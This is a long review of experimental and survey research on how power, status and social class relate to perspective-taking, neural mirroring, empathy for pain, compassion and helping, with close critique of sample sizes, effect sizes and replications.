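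Taking someone's perspective does not guarantee judging them accurately. About two thirds of people asked to predict the outcome of an experiment expected that participants told to take another person's perspective would judge that person more accurately than participants without the instruction. Research on whether they do has given inconsistent results. Power could therefore make people consider other viewpoints less often, a tendency the forehead task is supposed to measure, without making them worse at reading emotions.

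### Power and respect

Status may explain some of the disagreement. *Looking Out From the Top* (Blader, Shirako and Chen, 2016) argued that earlier researchers had concentrated on power and neglected the respect that often comes with rank. Similarly, the search for the meta-analysis found no studies of status in the sense of other people's respect, so it had to rely on social class. Blader and colleagues predicted that high status would improve perspective-taking, whereas earlier work had reported that power reduced it. Their five studies, which used several forms of perspective-taking, supported the prediction and found that status and power had different effects.

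This could help explain the 2009 results. Schmid Mast and colleagues found that feeling respected and proud partly accounted for the greater accuracy of people with high power. If their participants felt respected as well as powerful, respect may have improved their judgment even though power alone would not have. Recall priming makes this hard to control, because one participant may remember captaining a team that admired her, while another may remember enforcing rules as an unpopular hall monitor. Two samples with different mixtures of such memories could produce opposite results, even if every participant followed the instructions.

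The explanation is plausible but not established. Feelings of respect and pride can affect performance in other ways, for example by improving people's mood or making them more willing to try. In a series of laboratory experiments by the sociologists Love and Davis, women were considerably more accurate than men at role-taking (putting oneself in another person's position), but this advantage faded when the women held high-status positions. This suggests that low status had made them more attentive, which is closer to the traditional view of power than to the findings of Blader and colleagues. However, a high-status position in an experiment may bring authority as well as respect, so the two sets of results may not concern the same thing.

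If respect does make people more attentive to others, one possible reason is that others can withdraw it. A surgeon with a secure contract keeps her authority over the operating room even if the nurses dislike her, but she keeps their respect only while they think well of her. Her status would therefore give her more reason than her power does to notice what they think. Alternatively, people who feel respected may be less preoccupied with themselves and so have more attention to spare. An experiment could help decide between these explanations by comparing people whose partners can take away their high status with people whose high status is guaranteed. If the first explanation is right, the people with guaranteed status should be less attentive.

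## Mirroring others' actions and pain

When someone watches another person pick up a cup, parts of the watcher's brain that would control the same movement become more active, even if the watcher's hand stays still. This is called motor resonance, and some psychologists think it helps people understand what others are doing and feeling. The claim that power weakens motor resonance comes mainly from an experiment with 45 people. Research on how the brain responds to other people's pain uses different measures, and its results conflict.

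### How researchers measure motor resonance

The main method is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil against the scalp gives off a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric current in the brain just below it. If the coil is over the part of the motor cortex that controls the thumb, the pulse makes a thumb muscle twitch, and electrodes on the skin record its size. The twitch is larger if that part of the cortex is more excitable when the pulse arrives, so researchers can keep the pulse strength constant and test whether watching a thumb move makes the twitch larger.

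In *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, Farwaha and Obhi (2019) first turned the stimulator down to the lowest strength that still produced a visible twitch more than half the time. They then gave each participant 30 pulses while the participant looked at a cross on a screen, and 30 more during videos of a hand squeezing a rubber ball between thumb and index finger. They timed the second set to the moments when the hand squeezed hardest. Each person's result was the percentage change in average twitch size from the first set to the second. For example, an increase from 1.0 to 1.2 millivolts would be a 20% change.

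A larger twitch during the video is not enough to show mirroring, because a person who finds the video more exciting than the cross may become more excitable throughout the motor cortex. Researchers can check for this by also recording from a muscle that the observed action doesn't use. If only the thumb twitches more during the video, the response is specific to the action. Farwaha and Obhi had no such control muscle, so they call their result motor cortical output rather than motor resonance.

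A less direct method uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain rhythm called mu weakens both when people move and when they watch others move. Researchers treat this weakening, called mu-suppression, as a sign of mirroring.

### The 2014 experiment

Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014), in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, used TMS to test whether feeling powerful reduces motor resonance. They randomly assigned 45 people to three groups. According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *Laurier-led study helps explain why the boss ignores you* (2013), the high-power and low-power groups did recall priming, and the neutral group wrote about their previous day. Everyone then watched videos of a right hand squeezing a rubber ball three to seven times while the researchers stimulated the motor cortex.

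People in the high-power group showed less motor resonance than people in the low-power group. Obhi said the neutral group showed "a moderate degree of activation", which suggests its average was between the other two. But neither the abstract nor the university's press release reports a significant difference between the high-power and neutral groups, the comparison that would show whether gaining power reduces mirroring.

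The experiment was probably too small to settle this. Its 45 participants were split evenly into groups of 15, and two groups of that size must differ by a *d* of about 0.75 to reach statistical significance. Farwaha and Obhi planned their own study expecting a *d* of 1.19, based on this experiment and two others. If high and low power really differed by that much and the neutral group fell halfway between them, it would differ from each by about 0.6. A difference of that size would usually not be significant, even though power had reduced mirroring and powerlessness had increased it.

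Other work from the same laboratory shows why the neutral group matters. In a 2019 interview with Howard Kaplan, Obhi described research on left frontal brain activity, which he links to readiness to act. Powerful people showed more of it than powerless people, but neutral people showed "quite a bit" too, so he concluded that the difference seemed to come from the low-power group. The low-power group could also account for the difference in motor resonance.

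Obhi explains the 2014 result by suggesting that mimicking people creates rapport, which a junior person needs to gain access to resources and a powerful person may not need. This is close to the idea that people attend to those they depend on. However, the hand in the video belonged to a stranger who could neither help nor harm the participants. If the explanation is right, remembering dependence on one person must have made participants more responsive to another. That is possible, since someone just humiliated by a boss may be more watchful with everyone, but the experiment changed how participants felt, not how much they depended on the person they watched.

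### Leaders and followers on Instagram

There is no known direct replication of the 2014 experiment. In the closest follow-up, Farwaha and Obhi used similar videos and the same kind of stimulation but replaced the essays with a count of Instagram followers. Participants logged in to their accounts, wrote down how many people followed them and how many they followed, and circled the larger number. They also marked their standing among their peers on a ladder. The researchers called people with more followers than accounts they followed "leaders" and the rest "followers".

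Farwaha and Obhi recruited 38 students, but excluded ten because their twitches were unclear or the signal was too noisy, and another as an outlier. Among the 14 remaining followers, the average twitch was 13.9% larger during the videos than during the cross. Among the 13 leaders, it was 26.2% smaller. The difference between the groups was large (*d* = 1.15), but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.0. When they analysed the first and second halves of the session separately, the followers' twitches were larger during the videos in both halves, while the leaders' showed no reliable change in either. The evidence that leaders respond less than followers is therefore stronger than the evidence that watching the hand suppressed the leaders' response.

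The effect is in the same direction as the 2014 result, but nobody assigned the students to be leaders or followers. People who attract many followers may differ in personality from people who mostly follow others, and that difference could affect their motor response. Twelve of the 13 leaders were women, compared with nine of the 14 followers. A large following is also closer to status than to power, because a student with 900 followers may control nothing that any of them needs. The result therefore counts against the idea that respect makes people more attentive to others, though an Instagram following is a crude measure of respect.

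In *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, a doctoral thesis that Obhi supervised, Farwaha (2021) extended the work to behaviour. In community samples, people with higher class or more power were less prone to imitate another person's movements automatically. Instagram leaders also mimicked a partner less than followers did during an online conversation. These conceptual replications make it less likely that the 2014 result was a fluke. But they come from the same laboratory, so independent researchers still need to repeat the original experiment with more people and a control muscle. The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014) noted that scientists recommended repeating it with a larger group.

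Research on social class offers some independent support. *Social class affects neural empathic responses* (Varnum, Blais and colleagues, 2015) mentions a related experiment by the same researchers, in which people of higher class showed weaker mu-suppression while watching others move. Because the experiment compared people who already differed in class, it cannot show that class caused the difference.

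### Responses to other people's pain

To study responses to others' pain, researchers often use EEG to record the brain's electrical activity in the first second after a person sees a picture of someone in pain. They average the recordings over many pictures, which leaves a series of peaks and troughs. Galang, Jenkins and Obhi, in *Exploring the effects of visual perspective on the ERP components*, distinguish an early emotional part, called N2, from later parts such as P3 that reflect a more deliberate evaluation.

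A large peak alone is weak evidence of empathy, since a brightly coloured picture can also produce one. Researchers therefore subtract the response to harmless pictures from the response to painful ones. If power reduces empathy for pain, this difference should be smaller in people who feel powerful.

In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (2019), Ma, Wu and Zhang tested this with 38 students at Henan University, half of whom had recalled having power and half lacking it. The students looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations and rated the pain on a nine-point scale. The researchers measured four brain responses. Two differed between painful and harmless pictures, but power did not reliably alter that difference in any of the four. The high-power group's average rating of the painful pictures, 5.94, was also not reliably different from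 the low-power group's 5.60.

The abstract also emphasizes that the high-power group had a larger response about a tenth of a second after any picture appeared. But this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and it does not concern empathy for pain, because it also occurred with harmless pictures. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small and that it lacked a neutral group. With 19 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study does not support the claim that power dulls the response to pain, and it is only weak evidence against that claim.

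In 2021 Obhi's laboratory reported an effect opposite to the usual claim. The researchers used a double-blind version of recall priming to keep the experimenter's expectations from influencing the results. Participants then saw pictures of hands in pain or not in pain. The early N2 response to pain appeared in both the high-power and low-power groups, but the later P3 response appeared only in the high-power group. The researchers tentatively suggested that power leaves the first emotional reaction unchanged and that feeling powerless alters how people later evaluate the pain.

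This result is hard to reconcile with the 2014 experiment on motor resonance. The same laboratory used much the same essay task in both studies. Compared with people who felt powerless, people who felt powerful responded less to a hand squeezing a ball but evaluated a hand in pain at least as fully. Power may affect the mirroring of actions but not the response to pain. Alternatively, at least one of the results may be due to chance, which is a real risk with small samples and several brain responses to choose from.

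Two studies in *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge, support the usual claim that power reduces empathy. Participants looked at photographs of painful injections into someone's hand and later answered questions about their sense of power. Those who felt more powerful in general had weaker empathic responses. But both results are correlations, and temperament could explain them.

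Varnum and colleagues found a similar pattern for social class. They showed neutral and pained faces to 58 people in the United States, with an average age of 21, and asked them only to watch for occasional scrambled faces. They combined family income, parents' education and participants' ranking of themselves in society into one measure of class. People of higher class had a smaller brain response to pained faces relative to neutral ones, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.28 at two of the nine electrode sites. The correlations at the other seven were also negative but not significant. With 58 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.27 runs from about −0.5 to just below zero, so the true relation could be substantial or negligible. Income alone was not significantly related to the brain response at any site.

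The same participants filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy, and those of higher class described themselves as more concerned for others (*r* = 0.29). Varnum and colleagues suggest that people of higher class may overestimate their empathy. This assumes that the brain response measures empathy better than the questionnaire does. However, the brain response was unrelated to overall questionnaire scores and may have little to do with concern for others. The study did not record whether participants helped anyone, so it cannot show which measure better predicts how people treat others.

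### Giving orders to hurt someone

None of these experiments gave the viewer any control over the person in pain. In an experiment with a real chain of command, participants in a brain scanner could order an assistant to give another participant a mildly painful electric shock, in return for a small payment. A live video showed the victim's hand, which twitched with each shock. In some rounds the participant decided freely whether to order a shock, as a commander would, and in others only passed on the experimenter's order.

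The researchers had expected people who passed on orders to respond less to the victim's pain than people who made the decision, but activity in brain regions associated with empathy was equally low in both roles. It was lower than in people who had pressed the shock button themselves in an earlier, closely matched experiment. Earlier experiments had also found that people responded less to a victim's pain when they had been ordered to cause it.

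On this evidence, people may respond less to others' pain when someone else carries out their decisions, but having the authority to decide does not itself reduce their response. Authority and delegation often go together because people with power can hand unpleasant tasks to others. A company director who has a manager announce redundancies may be less moved than the manager who has to sit across from each employee. A director who delivered the news in person might respond as strongly as anyone else.

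The comparison has weaknesses. The people who pressed the button took part in a different experiment, and only 23 of the original 40 participants had usable scans. The researchers left out of the scan analysis 12 people who had ordered too few shocks for a reliable measurement. The people most reluctant to hurt the victim may also have been the most affected by the victim's pain, so the remaining group may have been less responsive to it than people in general.

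### From less mirroring to less concern

The conclusion that powerful people care less about others follows from the 2014 experiment only if motor resonance contributes to concern. The usual argument is that mirroring someone's actions leads people to mimic them, and that mimicry creates rapport and kindness.

Whether resonance leads to mimicry is uncertain, even in work from the laboratory that proposed the link. In an earlier thesis, *Investigating the Relationship Between Motor Resonance and Nonconscious Mimicry*, Hogeveen (2010) found only a moderate correlation between the two and concluded that resonance alone may not be enough to produce mimicry. Attitudes, motives and the social situation probably also contribute. Farwaha and Obhi write that direct evidence linking motor activity to empathy is scarce, and that they cannot say what role mirroring plays in empathy. They still propose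 using mirroring as a marker of sensitivity to other people's behaviour. This more modest claim would be reasonable if someone showed that people with stronger resonance notice more about others.

Mirroring and concern can also occur separately in ordinary life. A boxer watching an opponent's shoulder may mirror the start of a punch very well and feel no concern for him. Someone who reads a text from a friend whose father has died can feel deep concern without seeing any movement to mirror. A nurse who has given thousands of injections may hardly react to the sight of a needle while taking great care not to hurt her patient.

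Reduced attention could explain the 2014 result just as well. If people who feel powerful take less interest in a stranger squeezing a ball, their motor cortex may respond less because they are barely watching. Farwaha and Obhi asked participants to count the squeezes, which encourages watching but does not guarantee that everyone watches equally closely. If inattention is the cause, the lower resonance would be a result of it rather than a separate effect of power, and might disappear when the other person was doing something the observer cared about.

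An experiment could test the link between resonance and concern directly by measuring people's resonance and then giving them a chance to make a sacrifice to help someone. If power reduces resonance but not helping, or if the people whose resonance falls most are no less helpful than the others, then a weaker response in the motor cortex does not imply less concern.

### Does power cause brain damage?

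Popular accounts have turned this research into the claim that power causes brain damage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* is more restrained, but still says that feeling powerful can "impede the brain's empathic functioning". The experiment it describes measured only the response of a thumb muscle while people watched a ball. The Varsity's headline presented an experiment on remembered power as a finding about the rich.

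Hogeveen and colleagues randomly assigned people to write different essays, and the groups' motor responses differed shortly afterwards. They did not look for brain damage, and writing an essay does not injure the brain. It can change a person's state of mind, and with it how the brain responds for a while. Motor resonance also rises and falls for other reasons, without any injury or healing. Hogeveen, Chartrand and Obhi found that mu-suppression increased after a short interaction in which someone had mimicked the participant.

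The researchers describe the effect as changeable. Obhi told Kaplan that a middle manager can be the least powerful person in one meeting and the most powerful in the next, and that such shifts can change how the brain processes other people. His co-author Michael Inzlicht said, according to The Varsity, that everyone has the mental apparatus for empathy but that using it depends on motivation.

Obhi has also speculated that the effect could be larger in chief executives and political leaders, whose work reminds them of their power every day. Years of power might change people's habits of attention in ways that are slow to reverse, or leaders might get used to power and stop feeling anything special about it. An experiment that lasts less than a day cannot show which happens. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people before they gained power, while they held it and after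 they lost it.

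## Responding to distress and helping

The last two claims about power are that powerful people feel less for others and help them less. There is little direct evidence about feeling. *Epidemiology of compassion* (Addiss, Richards and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 82 studies of factors that might make people more or less compassionate, and only one tested the social power of the person giving compassion. There is more research on helping, and much of it finds that power can make people more considerate.

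### Conversations about suffering

For *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) paired 118 undergraduates with strangers of the same sex. Each student first filled in a questionnaire on their sense of power, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want". The partners then took turns talking for about five minutes about an event from the past five years that had caused them great suffering, while the other listened. Three in ten conversations were about death or terminal illness, and others were about break-ups, divorce or loneliness.

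After each turn, the talkers rated their distress, and the listeners rated their own distress and compassion. Van Kleef and colleagues also recorded the listeners' heartbeats to measure respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the slight speeding up and slowing down of the heart with each breath. This variation reflects the influence of the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, and the researchers interpreted an increase in it as a sign that listeners were regulating their emotions.

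The table shows how strongly each response rose with the talker's distress. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average sense of power.

| Listener's response | Low sense of power | High sense of power |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Compassion | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Heart-rate regulation | −0.22 | 0.37 |

A slope of 0.36 means that when a talker was one standard deviation more distressed, the listener was 0.36 standard deviations more distressed, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. Only the slopes of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.37 differed reliably from zero. Independent raters judged that listeners with a higher sense of power had heard more intense stories, so milder stories cannot explain the pattern.

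The slopes in this study measure how closely listeners' feelings followed the talker's distress, not how much they felt on average. A listener who felt equally warm towards every talker, however upset, would also have a flat slope. The slopes alone therefore don't establish that power decreases empathy and compassion, which is the heading under which Tobore cites the study.

The listeners' average sense of power was 5.19 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so a "low" score, one standard deviation below the average, was about 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale. The study therefore compared students who felt very influential with students who felt moderately influential, and none of them had any power over their partner.

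The heart-rate result is hard to interpret. If powerful listeners were calming themselves, something had presumably begun to upset them, which does not fit well with the idea that powerful people are unmoved by others' suffering. Van Kleef and colleagues call their interpretation of it more speculative.

### Noticing distress and wanting to respond

Powerful listeners might have responded less because they were already in a better mood, because they failed to notice the talker's distress, or because they had less reason to get involved. Van Kleef and colleagues tested all three explanations. Students with a higher sense of power started out happier and less distressed, but adjusting for this did not weaken the results.

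The researchers asked listeners to rate how distressed the talker had been, to find out whether they had noticed the distress. These ratings correlated with the talkers' own at 0.24 among listeners in the lower half for sense of power and 0.22 among those in the upper half. Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that powerful people noticed distress as well as others did but were less motivated to respond.

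The evidence that both groups noticed distress equally well is weaker than it looks. Both correlations are low, so neither group was good at judging distress. With about 59 people in each half, the true correlations could differ by as much as 0.35 in either direction. A second test, using the whole range of power scores, also found no significant difference in accuracy. But its estimate was −0.14, which is in the direction expected if powerful people notice distress less. That is not far from the −0.20 that the researchers counted as a significant effect of power on shared distress.

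The evidence that motivation plays a role is stronger. Listeners with a higher sense of power had less desire to get to know their partner. After the researchers adjusted for this desire, low-power listeners' distress and compassion no longer rose with the talker's distress. Talkers also felt less connected to listeners with a higher sense of power, a result that doesn't rely on the listeners' own reports.

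However, the students answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so their compassion could have produced the desire for friendship instead of resulting from it. Someone moved by a stranger's story may want to know that stranger better. Some of the questions, such as whether they felt close to the other person, also nearly measure the emotional response itself.

Because the researchers measured power rather than assigning it, other differences between the students could also explain the results. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerful may already have good social networks and so be less interested in making new friends. A student with a full social life might listen politely to a stranger's account of a divorce and seek no further contact, even if power had not changed her capacity to care about others.

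### Power, empathy and attitudes to violence

In the first experiment of *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) assigned 146 Chinese students to recall either having power or being under someone else's control. There was no neutral group. The students then rated statements about their current state, such as how sensitive they felt to other people's emotions. Those who recalled having power averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for those who recalled being under someone else's control, a very large difference (*d* = 1.45).

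The students also took an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when words for violent acts share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, and a larger gap in speed indicates a more negative automatic evaluation of violence. Both groups evaluated violence negatively, but the high-power group did so less strongly, averaging 0.99 compared with 1.25 for the other group.

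Guo and Yun used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a remainder. The analysis attributed 0.10 of the 0.26-point difference to lower empathy and 0.16 to everything else. The data fit a path from power to empathy to attitudes, but they do not show that lower empathy changed the attitudes, because the researchers randomly assigned the essays but not the empathy. Remembering a bullying boss might make a student anxious, for example, and anxiety might make him both more alert to other people's moods and more averse to violence. Empathy would then appear to explain part of the effect even if it had no influence on attitudes. To rule this out, researchers would have to raise or lower empathy by itself and see whether attitudes changed.

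The size of the difference in empathy raises a further doubt. The two groups differed by only 0.55 standard deviations in how powerful they felt, or about 0.62 after correcting for the questionnaire's imprecision. If the essays had affected empathy only by changing how powerful people felt, and the relation between the two was roughly linear, the difference in empathy could not have exceeded that, but it was more than twice as large. The essays must have changed something else too, perhaps mood or the participants' idea of what the researchers expected.

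In a second experiment, 178 students completed a questionnaire on empathic concern and then searched a grid for hidden words about power or powerlessness. Those who searched for words about power again evaluated violence less negatively, but the difference was smaller (*d* = 0.41). It was largest among students with low empathic concern and absent among those with high concern. Neither experiment measured how participants treated other people.

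### People who become more considerate with power

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, asked whether the effect of power depends on who receives it. They compared people with a communal orientation, who help because others need it, with people with an exchange orientation, who expect something comparable in return. They predicted that communal people associate power with responsibility and exchange-oriented people associate it with self-interest. They used words to bring power to mind in one study and cues in the participants' surroundings in two others. According to *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017), power made communal people act more responsibly than in a control condition.

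Côté, Kraus and colleagues (2011) found a related pattern for understanding others in *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy*. In three studies with university and adult samples, people who were more inclined to benefit others judged others' emotions more accurately, and this association was stronger when power was high. One of the studies used a physiological indicator of prosocial orientation, so the result does not depend entirely on self-reported kindness. By contrast, research on couples found that being in charge of a conflict conversation made more self-focused partners less accurate.

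Briefly focusing on someone else may also be enough to make people feel more responsible for others. Scholl and colleagues asked 76 students to write about a happy event, such as passing a test, that had happened to them or to someone they knew. All then imagined organizing a big sports event and made decisions that affected the athletes, such as whether to require drug tests. Those who had written about someone else felt more responsible for other people's situation, averaging 6.99 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.36 for those who had written about themselves. They did not see more opportunity for themselves in the role.

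In the next experiment, 85 students did the same writing task and then imagined being either a manager or an assistant:

| Role | Wrote about another person | Wrote about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 6.57 | 5.95 |
| Assistant | 5.13 | 5.46 |

Managers felt reliably more responsible than assistants only after writing about another person. Among managers alone, the difference between the two writing tasks fell just short of significance. Managers were no more inclined than assistants to treat the other person as a means to an end. However, the managers had no real assistants to look after, and the ratings may partly reflect how participants think a manager ought to feel.

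Tost and Johnson (2019) argue in *The prosocial side of power* that formal authority itself creates a sense of responsibility, because people in organizations expect managers to use their power kindly and managers know that their subordinates depend on them. This responsibility, they argue, leads managers to feel solidarity with their staff. A ward sister who knows that a junior nurse can't get home for Christmas without her approval may think about that nurse's plans more than a colleague of equal rank would. This account emphasizes the other person's dependence on the powerholder, whereas Van Kleef and colleagues emphasize that the powerholder no longer depends on the other person. Both could happen at once and have opposite effects.

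How people think they got their power may matter too. In three studies with 926 participants, powerholders who saw their power as entrusted to them were more inclined to consider others' perspectives, share others' feelings and act altruistically than those who saw it as an achievement. The studies compared powerholders with each other, so they don't show whether either group cared more or less than people without power.

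### Helping when it costs something

People sometimes help to look good, which makes it hard to tell whether power affects their concern or their interest in being admired. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* by studying help that doesn't raise the helper's status and may damage it. In role experiments with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more likely than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help at the expense of their reputation. In one experiment, they were also more likely to do so than people in low-power roles.

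In one study, 150 people played an anonymous dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide something between themselves and a stranger who has no say. People who felt more powerful gave more, and people who felt they had higher status gave less. Among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status on the platform were slower to speak up for others.

People with power could appear more helpful than people with status either because power makes people more helpful or because status makes them more cautious. The Twitter result fits the second explanation, since someone with many admirers has more to lose by taking an unpopular stand. Only the comparison with low-power roles bears directly on whether power increases helping, and even that comparison has no neutral group.

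Hadar and colleagues' results also complicate the finding by Blader and colleagues that status improves perspective-taking. Depending on others' good opinion may make people both very aware of what others think and unwilling to help when helping is unpopular. For example, a popular teacher may know how miserable a bullied colleague is but say nothing in the staff meeting for fear of losing the other teachers' approval.

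But a lack of respect can also make powerful people less helpful. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a survey of 78 full-time employees and an experiment with 142 people that varied power and status separately. In both, low status went with less helping, but only among people with high power. This resembles what Fast and colleagues found with demeaning tasks. The studies are small, but together with those of Hadar and colleagues they suggest that the effect of respect depends on the kind of help. Respect may make everyday favours more likely by reducing resentment, but make people reluctant to give help that could risk their reputation.

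A greater sense of power, which was associated with weaker responses to distress in Van Kleef and colleagues' study, can also be associated with more helping. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports that, among 193 people, those who felt more powerful were more prosocial towards both people who might repay them and people who would not. In an experiment with 199 others, having power made people more grateful than lacking it did, and gratitude was associated with more reciprocal helping. But the difference in gratitude may have arisen because lacking power reduced it, rather than because having power increased it.

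### Lowering concern or revealing it

These results have two main interpretations. Power may lower people's concern for others, or it may free people to act on the motives they already have, because they face fewer constraints and have less need to please anyone. If the second is right, power would make a kind person more helpful and a selfish person more selfish.

Average results often can't distinguish these interpretations. Suppose that before a promotion, a considerate nurse agrees to 7 out of 10 requests to swap shifts and a self-interested one agrees to 3. If power lowers concern for others, the figures might fall to 5 and 1. If it frees people to act on their existing motives, they might change to 9 and 1, leaving the average at 5. But in a hospital with three self-interested nurses for every considerate one, those same changes would lower the average from 4 to 3, even though the considerate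 nurses had become more generous. Two research teams could therefore find opposite average effects just because they recruited different people.

To separate the interpretations, researchers must measure people's motives beforehand and test whether power makes considerate people more helpful. The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to doing this. Communal people acted more responsibly when reminded of power, whereas they should have acted less responsibly if power simply lowered concern. Côté and colleagues' findings support the same conclusion, although the stronger association between kindness and accuracy could also arise if power made unkind people less accurate and left kind people unchanged.

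The second experiment by Guo and Yun fits less well with the idea that power brings out existing motives. Students with high empathic concern should then have evaluated violence more negatively after finding words about power, but their evaluations didn't change. High concern seemed to protect them from an effect of power, as one would expect if power lowers concern mainly in people who have little to begin with.

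*From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) suggests a simpler possibility, that power makes people more likely to act. In a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict, people who recalled having power were more likely to act whether acting would help or harm the others. This doesn't easily fit the view that power lowers concern, which predicts less helpful action. It also differs from the view that power reveals people's motives, because what mattered was whether the situation called for acting or holding back. A boss who has just been reminded of his power might be as quick to give one employee an advance on his wages as to dismiss another.

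The evidence on helping weakly favours the view that power frees people to act on their motives. Detecting that power affects two kinds of people differently usually takes a larger sample than detecting an average effect, and several of these experiments had fewer than 50 people in each condition. Körner and colleagues found that bringing power to mind with words is unreliable. The view is also easy to defend after the fact, since anyone can explain a manager's cruelty by saying that he must always have been cruel. This explanation can be tested only if someone measured his motives before he became a manager.

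The evidence about feeling is even less decisive, because Van Kleef and colleagues did not examine whether powerful listeners with a communal orientation responded differently from the rest. Their preferred explanation, that the powerful had less desire to connect, fits both interpretations. A lonely student may feel for a stranger partly because she hopes to make a friend. A student who has all the friends he wants may not, but his response to a stranger would not tell us how he responds when his sister is ill.

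## Whether wealth and social class show the same pattern

Writing an essay about being in charge changes how a participant feels for a few minutes, whereas social class usually lasts for years. A surgeon from a wealthy family has had decades to get used to her advantages. If security and influence make people less responsive to others, researchers should be able to find a difference between people like her and people who struggle to pay the rent.

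Researchers cannot assign people to a social class at random. A surgeon and a hospital cleaner differ in education, health, working hours and neighbourhood, and any of these could affect how they treat a stranger. Class also combines money, authority and respect, which experiments on power try to separate. The surgeon's salary protects her from unexpected bills, her post gives her authority over junior doctors, and her profession earns her respect. A difference in behaviour between the classes would not show which of these mattered.

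### Early studies in which poorer people were kinder

*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) summarizes why many psychologists expected poorer people to be more considerate. In this view, people with little money face more threats and cannot afford to be independent, so they have to rely on others. This makes them more attentive to other people, and therefore more concerned and more helpful.

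Several studies seemed to confirm this. Kraus, Côté and Keltner reported in 2010 that people of lower social class judged emotions more accurately, both in photographs and when interacting with a partner in person. In 2012, Stellar and colleagues reported that people of lower social class described themselves as more compassionate and felt more compassion while watching a video of people suffering.

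The best-known work on helping is *Having less, giving more* (Piff and colleagues, 2010). In its four studies, lower-class people gave more points to a stranger, thought people should donate a larger share of their salary to charity, and handed over more points in a game that depended on trusting a partner. They also gave more of their time to help a lab partner who had arrived late. Compassion and a stronger belief in equality statistically accounted for part of the difference.

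Two years later, Piff and colleagues published seven studies of unethical behaviour. People of higher class were more likely to lie in a negotiation, take goods from others and approve of misconduct at work, such as overcharging customers to earn a bonus. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky argued in 2015 that class predicts selfishness more than dishonesty, and that a greater sense of power explains the selfishness.

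Guinote and colleagues came closer to an experiment by telling students that their department or art school had high or low prestige. Students who believed it had low prestige picked up more of the pens that an experimenter pretended to drop. Telling students this changed their status but not how much money they had.

### Repeating the early studies

These studies were small. According to Korndörfer and colleagues, the samples ranged from about 80 to 155 people in the 2010 work on giving and from about 90 to 274 in the 2012 work on ethics. Small studies often miss effects that exist, so a long run of successes is suspicious. The psychologist Gregory Francis estimated that, if the effects were real, all seven studies of unethical behaviour would have reached statistical significance about 2% of the time. This suggests that the 2012 article left out some unsuccessful studies or analyses, though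 it does not prove that the effect is false. Other researchers looked for a general tendency towards unethical behaviour among higher classes in a large, representative Dutch survey and did not find one.

Some of the work on giving has also failed to replicate. In *Having less, giving more?* (2019), Stamos and colleagues reported two preregistered replications that found no significant relation between class and prosocial behaviour.

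The evidence on reading emotions is more mixed. PsyPost's *Higher class individuals are worse at reading emotions* describes studies with results similar to those of Kraus, Côté and Keltner. In two online samples of 300 and 452 Americans, people of lower class tended to be better at inferring what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. In a third sample, 138 students moved objects on a screen according to what an on-screen character could see, and those of lower class again did better. But the meta-analysis on hierarchy and accurate judgment found that people of higher class tended to score better on standard tests. These tests often require a good vocabulary, which could favour educated people even if they were no better at reading faces.

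Self-ratings of compassion also conflict. Varnum and colleagues found that people of higher social class rated themselves as more concerned for others, while Stellar and colleagues found the opposite.

### Surveys of thousands of people

Korndörfer and colleagues tested the claim about helping in large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. Across eight studies, people of higher class were more likely to donate to charity, gave away a larger share of their income, volunteered more and reported helping more in everyday life. In a trust game with 1,421 people, they were also more trusting and more trustworthy towards a stranger. The size of the relation varied by country and measure of class, but the researchers never found the expected negative effect of higher class.

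The result on donations seems to contradict a familiar statistic, but that statistic covers only people who gave. In American data from 2007, donors with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3% of it to charity, while donors with an average income of $158,388 gave 2.1%. Poorer households are less likely to give at all, so including non-donors can reverse the pattern. Suppose two of ten poor households give 5% of their income, and eight of ten rich households give 2%. Averaged over all ten households in each group, the poor give 1% and the rich give 1.6%.

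Both calculations are correct. Comparing only donors measures how much people give once they decide to give, while comparing all households also takes into account whether they give at all. The comparison of all households is therefore the one that shows whether rich people in general give away a larger share of their income.

### The meta-analysis of 471 studies

*Social class and prosociality* (2025), the largest synthesis, by Wu and colleagues, combines 1,106 effect sizes from 471 studies in 60 societies to test two competing theories. According to the risk management perspective, poorer people help more because they survive hardship by building networks of mutual aid (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). According to the resource perspective, richer people help more because helping is less of a burden for them.

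The pooled correlation was 0.065, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.055 to 0.075, so people of higher class were slightly more prosocial. If people were split in half by class and again by how much they help, assuming a bell-shaped spread, about 52% of the higher-class half would be in the more helpful half, compared with 48% of the lower-class half.

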